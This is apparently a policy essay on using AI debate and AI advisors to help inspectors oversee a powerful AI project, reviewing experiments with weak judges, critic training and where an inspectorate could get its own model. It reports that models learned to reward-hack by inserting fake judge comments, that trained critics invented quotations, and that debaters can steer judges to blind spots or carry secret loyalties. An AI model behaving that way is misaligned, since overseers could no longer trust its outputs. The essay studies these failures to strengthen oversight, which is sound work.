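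The number of turns may also matter. The one- and two-turn debates produced no overall gain in accuracy, while both of the recent studies with three rounds found one. With only one turn, each side can make its case but has no chance to expose the other's false statements.

The baselines also differ, and it is much easier for debate to beat a consultant who lies half of the time than an AI that is right three-quarters of the time. To find out whether debate is worthwhile, an inspectorate would have to compare its inspectors' accuracy after a debate with their current accuracy, using questions that resemble their work.

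### AI systems may not have defended falsehoods very well

Training encourages most commercial AI models to tell the truth, which may make them poor advocates for a false statement. Carro and colleagues worried that their two debaters would drift toward the same position and just word it differently, so they required each debater to argue consistently, even if this meant denying that supersonic airliners had ever existed.

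An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), measured what AI models believed about a set of questions before asking them to argue. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. But in direct comparisons, their arguments for the opposite positions tended to get higher quality ratings, so an overseer could not tell that a model was arguing against its own beliefs just by looking for weak writing.

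Jones and colleagues found something similar in experiments where a single persuader tried to change people's answers. Persuaders assigned a false position admitted defeat much more often than those assigned a true one, and those who admitted defeat usually failed to persuade. Some of the truth's advantage in that study may therefore have come from persuaders giving up.

An organization with something to hide would not choose an AI that gives up in a debate. It could train one to defend the organization's statements without hesitation, and laboratory results would then overstate how well judges can tell who is right. The challenger may also argue badly against a project that has deceived it too, if its developer's models are reluctant to attack claims they believe.

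### How much is 58% worth?

The improvement that Carro and colleagues found is probably real. Judges moved toward the right answer far more often than away from it, and the change remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. But the final accuracy of 57.6% comes from only 92 people, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true figure could be as low as 50%. With so few judges, chance could also explain the gap of about 9 points between debate and consultancy.

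Taken at face value, the figure means that a single judge would reach the wrong verdict in 42 of every 100 cases. Suppose that one project in 20 breaks the agreement, and that a judge is equally accurate about honest and dishonest projects. If the judge decides after a debate that a project has cheated, the probability that it did rises from 5% to just under 7%. A panel could not accuse a government on that basis, but it might reasonably use such a verdict to decide which log to request next.

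If the panel were as accurate as the judges who saw genuine quotations (84%), the same verdict would raise the probability to about 22%. That is still far from proof, but it would justify a much closer look. To reach that accuracy, the panel would need records it could authenticate and a challenger allowed to search them.

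## What happens when the debaters are stronger than the judge, or unequal to each other?

In the newest experiments with human judges, the two debaters were copies of the same AI. But in an inspection, the project's AI may be more capable than both the inspectors and the challenger they bring. Most evidence about such gaps comes from experiments in which a weak AI model replaces the human judge. In these experiments, a critic helped the judge if it spotted wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Training debaters to win taught some of them to exploit the judge's mistakes. When one side was much stronger than the other, the most successful of four oversight methods worked only about half the time.

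### Why let a weak AI play the human?

To investigate whether people could judge a debate between AI systems far more capable than themselves, researchers have a weaker model judge stronger ones. Models are faster and cheaper than people, and researchers can choose a judge of whatever strength they want to study. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million model responses to nine sets of questions, a scale that would be impractical with people.

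But a weak model differs from a human judge in more than how much it knows. It learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may share mistakes with them that a person would not make. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, which developers train mostly to answer questions. Consistent with this, Carro and colleagues found that debates helped human judges more consistently than AI judges. An AI judge that only reads a transcript also cannot send someone to check physical evidence, such as the reading on a power meter.

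### An early mixed result

The 2024 experiments used Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, for both debaters. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. For some questions, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. The other questions covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. For these, the judge had the same information as the debaters and differed from them only in ability.

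Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every type of question. But consultancy was easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answers is a better test. When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so an inspection panel that can obtain a file should read it rather than listen to two AI systems argue about its contents.

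Debate helped much less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The two mid-strength judges gained little or nothing. The weakest judge did worse after a debate than on its own, perhaps because it could not follow the arguments. The judge that was as capable as the debaters also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues then studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it believed. A judge who heard only this AI tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people who had read arguments for both answers.

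### When does a critic help a weak judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that might explain the mixed results. A proposer wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, other judges heard only the proposer defending its answer, a setup called open consultancy.

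The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each type of verdict ("right" or "wrong"),

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

Debate raised this score in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking rather than summarizing what they had heard.

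| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
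| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are met. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions were met in the three successful pairings, where judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present.

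*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' summary of their work, describes one example of each outcome. In the successful example, a program had to build a tree of *n* connected points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The program rejected a request only if the total was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so a tree of three points can't have a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

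In the failed example, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was zero. The judge wrote in a table that the program handled zero separately, though the code did not, and confidently dismissed the objection. An inspection panel would make the same mistake if it wrote "consistent with the meter" next to a log entry that nobody had compared with the meter.

In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For a panel checking a dangerous model, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones.

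Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A panel with two days could therefore collect one short critique of each important claim instead of holding a long debate about a few of them.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain their success instead. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

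The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, which makes it more like an AI advisor giving a second opinion than a challenger who has to object. An inspectorate could run the same test on its own advisor, using old cases with known answers. It would compare the advisor's verdicts with those of unaided inspectors, then watch whether the inspectors check the advisor's objections or just repeat them.

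### Debaters trained to win

The critics in those pairings were ordinary models following instructions. A developer can instead train a model by rewarding it whenever it wins a debate. In an early success for this approach, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges reached the right answer 4 percentage points more often after the debaters were trained.

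In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training with more capable models and harder problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model grades another's answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. A weak AI judge is realistic here, since companies could use an older model to grade its successor. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to produce answers that earn high grades without being right.

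In the experiment, a Google model solved mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. Debate training worked as follows:

1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, criticizes the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A weaker judge, which can solve about 67% of such problems by itself, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right.
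4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge stays the same throughout.

The researchers compared this with training without Bob, and with training that used an answer key instead of the judge. The answer-key run shows roughly how well the model could do if its grader never made a mistake.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
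|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy that the model lost by learning from a weak judge instead of an answer key. That sounds better than it is, because the whole gap was less than 5 points.

More importantly, as training went on without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for questions without an answer key, because then nobody can tell when to stop training.

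The model that trained without a critic learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A human organization could similarly fill its briefing with remarks about what independent reviewers had already confirmed.

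### Critics also learn to exploit the judge

Bob also exploited the judge in trial runs without a word limit. The critiques grew longer, and Bob won almost every debate because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Word limits stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

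Training weakened the effect of instructions to be honest. In most runs, the researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with Alice reduced his reward. An inspectorate should therefore give its challenger good instructions and also find out what the developer rewarded it for in training.

The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge. Replies had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which used critics that had not been trained to win. Replies may matter mainly when the critic has learned to mislead the judge, so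 a panel should let the project answer any accusation from a challenger the panel does not fully trust.

The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favored, but he made slow progress. When they rewarded him simply for labeling solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. A challenger might likewise know that the project's claim is false and still be unable to convince the inspectors.

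These results are all from mathematics, where problems have definite right answers. They also come from only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key.

### Does the critic need training too?

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of two other teams that studied the same question in 2026. Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics with a weak judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct answers because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the proposer and then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

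Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the choice of problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used had nearly mastered its problems before training began, so they weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The word limits on critiques may also explain why Bob did less damage.

Gould and colleagues simulated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge liked made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

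This suggests that an ordinary, untrained critic is good enough. But when Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic in preliminary runs, the results were no better than without a critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that trains for many steps can learn the weaknesses of a critic that never changes, while selecting from 50 finished solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so. If that is the explanation, an inspectorate has a further reason to change its challenger between inspections.

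### How debaters use a judge's blind spots

Judge hacking works because judges make systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists unusual prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of such errors in people.

Debate can make a few of these errors matter a great deal. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer a debate toward the judge's blind spots. Suppose a debate about the training run could end on any of 1,000 narrow questions, and the inspectors would get ten of them wrong. They would err 1% of the time if the final question were chosen at random. If the project's AI knows which ten and can choose the final question, the inspectors could err every time.

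For example, all five inspectors might assume that a data center that draws little power does little computing. The project could then win by leading the debate to a site with unusually efficient chips. The challenger might explain the mistake, but Irving and colleagues worried in their original proposal that such a correction may depend on facts that both AI systems accept and the judge does not.

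### Arguments that survive some human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to tolerate such errors without knowing where they are. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule *R* that marks the questions on which he will reject human judgment. The rule may mark only a limited share of them:

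Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn at random. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any such share of the answers.

In an inspection, Alice would be the project's AI and Bob the challenger. Suppose the project's claim rests entirely on the inspectors' judgment that one meter is genuine. Bob can reject that judgment, and the claim fails. If the meter, the electricity bills and the chip delivery records each support the claim separately, Bob would have to reject human judgment on all three, which might be more than he is allowed. So an honest project would need to supply several independent kinds of evidence, and it could lose if it had kept poor records.

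Irving acknowledges a serious gap in the proposal. Inspectors may be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually see, but about most of the strange questions a clever debater would lead them to. Choosing ε is also hard. In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure human error on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving suggests, among other things, comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams who have more time, or raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

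### Juries help only if their members err differently

Voting modestly improved the results of the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy for blind spots, but warns that juries can make matters worse when their members share a bias. For example, if each of five judges had only a 40% chance of being right on a question that exploits a common misconception, the majority would be right only about 32% of the time.

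AI juries have this problem too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of different AI models and found that their errors were strongly correlated, so that, as the title indicates, nine judges were worth about two. A standard formula shows how easily this can happen. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

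*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to bring this down to two. Using models from several developers therefore does not guarantee several independent opinions.

An inspectorate could look for its inspectors' shared blind spots before a project's AI finds them. It could hold practice debates in which an AI tries to make the inspectors accept false statements about computing and model tests, then train them on any trick that fools most of the panel.

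### When the project has the stronger AI

The debaters in these experiments were usually equal in ability, even when both were stronger than the judge. Overseers who can obtain only an AI weaker than the project's own would face a harder problem. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that human judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates, and attributes most of those verdicts to mistakes by the debater defending the correct answer, mainly poor choices of quotations. A debater weaker than its opponent would presumably make such mistakes more often.

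Researchers often express the gap between two systems in Elo points, a rating method that comes from chess. If one player is ahead by *D* points, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Being right can make up for some of this lead. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues gave each debater separate Elo ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, and every debater had a higher rating when it was right. A challenger that is right therefore starts with a rating bonus. The table shows how its chance of winning would depend on the size of the bonus and on the project's lead. The bonuses are illustrative, since the real value varies with the question and the judge.

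| Project's lead (Elo points) | No bonus for the truth | Bonus of 200 | Bonus of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 800 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

An honest challenger is more likely to lose than win once the project's lead exceeds the bonus. Overseers can respond by getting a better system or increasing the bonus, for instance by demanding records that make true claims easy to prove.

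### How oversight scales with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, Mafia (a party game about identifying hidden enemies), a game about backdoors in computer code, and Wargames. The paper then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one.

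| Game | Calculated success when the general gap is 400 Elo points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did far better than the other games, but it still failed almost half of the time, which is too often for a panel to rely on it for an important verdict. Success rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Even if debate's rate stayed at 51.7%, it would succeed across two such gaps in succession only about 27% of the time (0.517 × 0.517).

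These figures come from particular games with AI players, so they do not predict how often an inspection would succeed. Their order may be more informative, since an overseer searching alone for something a stronger system has hidden seems to be worse off than one who can make that system defend a specific claim. The weak wardens that protected simulated people so well had an easier task than either overseer, because a warden only has to notice pressure tactics, not win an argument.

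The work also suggests when a gap should matter less. Engels and colleagues give each system a separate rating for each oversight game. This rating rises with general ability but levels off when a system is too weak to do the task at all or already does it about as well as possible. Adding up log entries is a task that systems can do almost perfectly, so once the challenger can add without mistakes and read the meters, a more capable opponent has little advantage. A debate about whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no obvious ceiling on performance, so the project's advantage in ability could decide the outcome.

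Overseers with a weaker AI should therefore try to turn broad claims into narrow ones that both systems can fully master. If a claim can't be narrowed this way, they might do better to demand more tests than to hold a debate.

### Would cooperation work better than debate?

If debate favors the more skillful debater, it might be better for the advisors not to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI advisors to settle their differences instead of trying to win. In each of up to five rounds, each advisor read the other's argument, looked for the crux (the point their disagreement depends on), and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weak AI judge then read the exchange and gave a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither advisor could change its answer.

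The test consisted of 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. On each question, exactly one of the two advisors had initially chosen the right answer.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both advisors | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger advisor's own answer | 64.6% |

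Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points. It also beat independent advice on average, though for only one of the two pairs of advisors. But a judge who ignored the discussion and always accepted the stronger advisor's answer would have done slightly better than with cooperation. To do this, overseers would have to know which advisor was stronger, which might vary by subject.

The judge contributed very little to the cooperative results. The advisors agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in more than 99% of those. When both advisors settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the verdict was almost always wrong too. Debate leaves more of the decision to the judge, which may be why it did about 3 to 4 points better than cooperation when the judges were stronger.

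The method also assumes that both advisors are sincerely looking for the truth, so it is unsuitable for a discussion between the project's AI and a challenger. If the project's AI were dishonest, it could hold its position until the challenger gave in. Overseers could use the method between two advisors of their own, provided they record each advisor's answer beforehand so that later agreement does not hide initial disagreement.

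## Where could the overseers' AI come from?

The inspection panel could use a copy of the project's own model, an older version of it, a rival developer's model, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), a model from a member government, or one built for the panel. The most capable options tend to be the least independent. Whichever model it chooses, the panel will also need access to the project's records, because an advisor that cannot read them can only criticize the project's arguments.

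| Source | Capability | Independence from the project | Cost to the panel | Who can alter or withdraw it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the project's model | Equal | Very low | Low | The project | The project and anyone it admits |
| Older frozen version | Weaker, and falling behind | Low | Low, plus hardware | Nobody, if the panel holds the file | The panel's experts, if it holds the file |
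| Rival's model | Close to equal | High, but the rival has its own interests | Commercial fees | The rival | Mainly the rival |
| Open-weight model | Some months behind | High | Hardware and staff | Nobody, once the panel has a copy | Anyone, though the training data may be secret |
| Member state's model | Varies | Depends on the state's stake in the project | Low | The state | The state and anyone it admits |
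| Model built for the panel | Probably the weakest, unless adapted from an existing model | Highest | High | The panel or its contractor | The panel |

These are rough judgments, and they assume that several developers have comparable models. No source does well in every column, so the panel might use two. An open-weight model on the panel's own hardware could read the secret records, and a rival developer's stronger model could criticize the project's written case, which would contain fewer secrets.

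### Using the project's own model

A copy of the project's model would be as skilled as the AI it had to check, and the project would have less reason to keep it away from confidential files. Several of the debate experiments used two copies of one model, so researchers know more about this arrangement than about debates between different systems.

The problem with giving overseers a copy of the project's AI is that the project trained it. The project could have given the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. Even without a secret loyalty, the copy would share the original's mistakes, so its agreement with the original would be weak evidence that the original is right.

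*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, requires that the company's independent evaluators hold no equity in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Inspectors who could not work without the project's model would not meet the operational part of this standard.

An older version is somewhat safer. Suppose the agreement required the project to deposit a copy of its model with the panel every six months. The panel could record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A model deposited in March could not have learned a cover story for a training run in October. It could still have a general loyalty to the project, and the project could rehearse its briefing against its own copy of the March model.

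The panel would pay for this protection in capability, which matters more in a technical debate than for spotting pressure tactics.

### Suppliers outside the project

A rival developer has no reason to protect the project and may have a model of similar quality. But it may want the project to fail inspection, since that could delay a competitor, or it may prefer a lenient panel because it expects its own inspection next year. The panel could allow for either motive more easily than for a hidden one, for example by checking the rival's accusations against the records before acting on them.

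A commercial developer's control over its model is harder to deal with. The developer usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can update the model between the first and second day of an inspection, restrict what the panel may use it for, or end the service.

A US court recently considered a supplier's control over its model. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court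 in California had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The case concerned a military customer, but a supplier's influence would matter to an inspectorate too. The panel could ask the rival for a fixed version of its model to run on the panel's own machines. The rival would probably hesitate, because anyone who copied the model file would have the rival's most valuable product.

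An open-weight model avoids this problem. The panel can keep its copy for as long as it likes, and outside researchers can study the same file for signs of tampering. The project can also download the model and practice against it, so the panel should keep its choice secret. Panel members may also argue about where the model comes from, because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese, which some governments in a joint project might not accept.

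These models are some months behind the best commercial ones. The panel's disadvantage would be larger, because developers have stronger models they have not released. If open models trailed the best commercial ones by six months, and the project had already used its newest model internally for four months, the panel's advisor would be ten months behind the AI it had to check.

A better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and files, could close some of that gap. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said at a conference session that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An inspectorate could build a harness for its own narrow job, with programs that add up log entries and compare them with meter readings. A harness would help much less in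 an open-ended argument about what a model might be able to do.

### Governments as suppliers

International inspectors have relied on governments for resources before. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments supplied much of the commission's intelligence and many of its staff, and the United States flew U-2 surveillance planes for it.

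This help made the inspections far more capable, but it also damaged them. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the UN agency. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had a good argument. At the end of that year, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors.

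A state that supplied the panel's AI would have similar opportunities. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could see every question the inspectors asked and every record they uploaded. A member of the joint project might also want the panel to accept the project's claims, while a state outside the project might mainly want the secrets. Blix's rule suggests that the panel should use a state's model only if the state hands it over, the panel runs it on machines the state cannot reach, and the state gets nothing back.

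The comparison has a limit. Inspectors could often test a tip about a weapons site by going there, but nobody can test an AI's loyalty that directly. A biased advisor could also influence hundreds of small judgments without giving the panel any false tips to check.

### Should a legislature have its own evaluator?

A parliamentary committee that oversees its government's AI faces this problem at home, because the government is both the supervised organization and a powerful customer of the companies that could supply the committee's advisor. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US Congress therefore needs its own means of testing AI models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

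1. Officials in every branch use the same few commercial models to research, summarize and draft, so a slight bias in one model could affect a great many decisions.
2. The agencies able to test these models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch.
3. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive itself.
4. The executive also has power over the developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and the Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips.
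5. A developer could therefore bias its model to please the executive without anyone asking it to.

The essay proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models government offices use and would report its results to Congress. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

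The essay argues from incentives and gives no example of an American model loyal to the executive. The incentives are still strong enough to justify a check, because a committee that waited for proof would have to get it from the agencies it supervises. One weakness, which the history of the Office of Technology Assessment illustrates, is that a legislature can close its own evaluator, and a governing party with a majority might do so just when the evaluator became inconvenient.

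The proposal would give Congress a way to test models, not a model of its own. That may be the better investment, because congressional offices already use commercial products and a team that tests them can help every committee at once. The team could also test any model that a committee wanted to use as an advisor. But developers would have to go beyond ordinary access and give the team each model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and training data. In an experiment the essay cites, auditors found a planted goal only when they could examine both.

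### Who pays?

An inspectorate could hardly afford to train a leading model from scratch. It could adapt an open-weight model for much less, or pay a contractor to do so, but it would still need engineers, hardware and repeated testing. Evaluation is already becoming expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

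Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. No settled system for either exists. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators.

The Security Council funded UNMOVIC, the second Iraq commission, from Iraqi oil revenue held in an account that the UN controlled. Iraq therefore paid for the inspections but could not stop the payments when it disliked the results. The governments behind a joint AI project could similarly put a fixed share of the project's budget into an account for the panel before the project starts.

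### If the project has no rivals

The table changes a great deal if the joint project holds the only frontier model, because the overseers can no longer turn to the rival's model. The member states' own models will fall behind if they have handed their best researchers and chips to the project. Open-weight models might fall further behind too, because they would depend on developers outside the project that could still afford to train and publish large models.

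The panel would then choose between the project's own capable model and a weaker independent one. It could also use both for different jobs. The project's model could search a million documents and list the records that bear on each claim, and the independent one could check the listed records and a random sample of the others. This would catch a false summary of a record, but it might miss a relevant record that the project's model left out, unless the sample included it.

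Governments would have the most influence over this before the project begins. They could make regular deposits of frozen models a condition of the agreement, reserve computing power for the panel, or pay a separate team to keep an independent model reasonably up to date. Once the project is ahead of everyone else, any new source would take years to build.

With a weaker advisor, the panel would also have to keep its debates to narrow claims, such as log totals.

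### An advisor needs the records

Suppose the project reports that a data center used 40 megawatts in March. An advisor that sees only this sentence can ask whether the figure is an average or a peak, but one that also has the meter files can find out that the meter was off for six days.

Recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how private records can change an expert's opinion. METR reviewed two parts of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The first covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe was low. But the private version of the report contained examples of worrying behavior and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR rated two routes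 to sabotage of safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public information suggested.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also used private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This kind of work takes time. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received an unedited report and 110 pages of additional material for an earlier review, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. An AI advisor might read such material within the panel's two days, but the project would still have to answer the questions.

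### Where should the advisor run?

An organization will resist sending its secrets to an overseer's computers, and it has some reason to. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An inspectorate holding records from the world's most advanced AI project would be a much more attractive target.

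Alternatively, the panel could take the advisor to the records. It could bring a computer with its model already installed, connect it to copies of the records in a room without outside network access, and leave the storage drives behind. The panel would have to control the computer, because if the model ran on the project's machines, the project could read the inspectors' questions or alter the answers.

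If the overseers used a rival company's model, the project would fear that its records might reach the rival, and the rival would fear that the project might copy its model. With an open-weight model, copying is not a concern because the weights are already public, and leaks to the developer are not a concern if the model has no connection to it. An open-weight model may therefore be a better choice than a stronger model for reading confidential files.

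春夏冬 explains that Anthropic normally withholds the internal design of its models from METR's staff because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak it by accident. The panel could reduce this risk by using an AI advisor and erasing its memory after the inspection, which is impossible with a person. It could also let the advisor read everything but report only a yes or no on each of 50 claims. Those answers would contain at most 50 bits of information, far too little to describe a model's design.

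But in the Google DeepMind experiments, verdicts helped people less than quotations did, and a bare "yes" would hide any doubt about what the records mean. The inspectors would do better to go to the secure room, read the important records with the advisor's help, and take only their own conclusions home.

### What outside evaluators can see today

The closest existing arrangements are at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both admitted outside evaluators in late 2026. The evaluators are people, not AI advisors, but they have to settle the same questions about access and secrecy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for three of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

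| Evaluator | Size or length | What it can see | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data or privileged legal material, and normally no model designs |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
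| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

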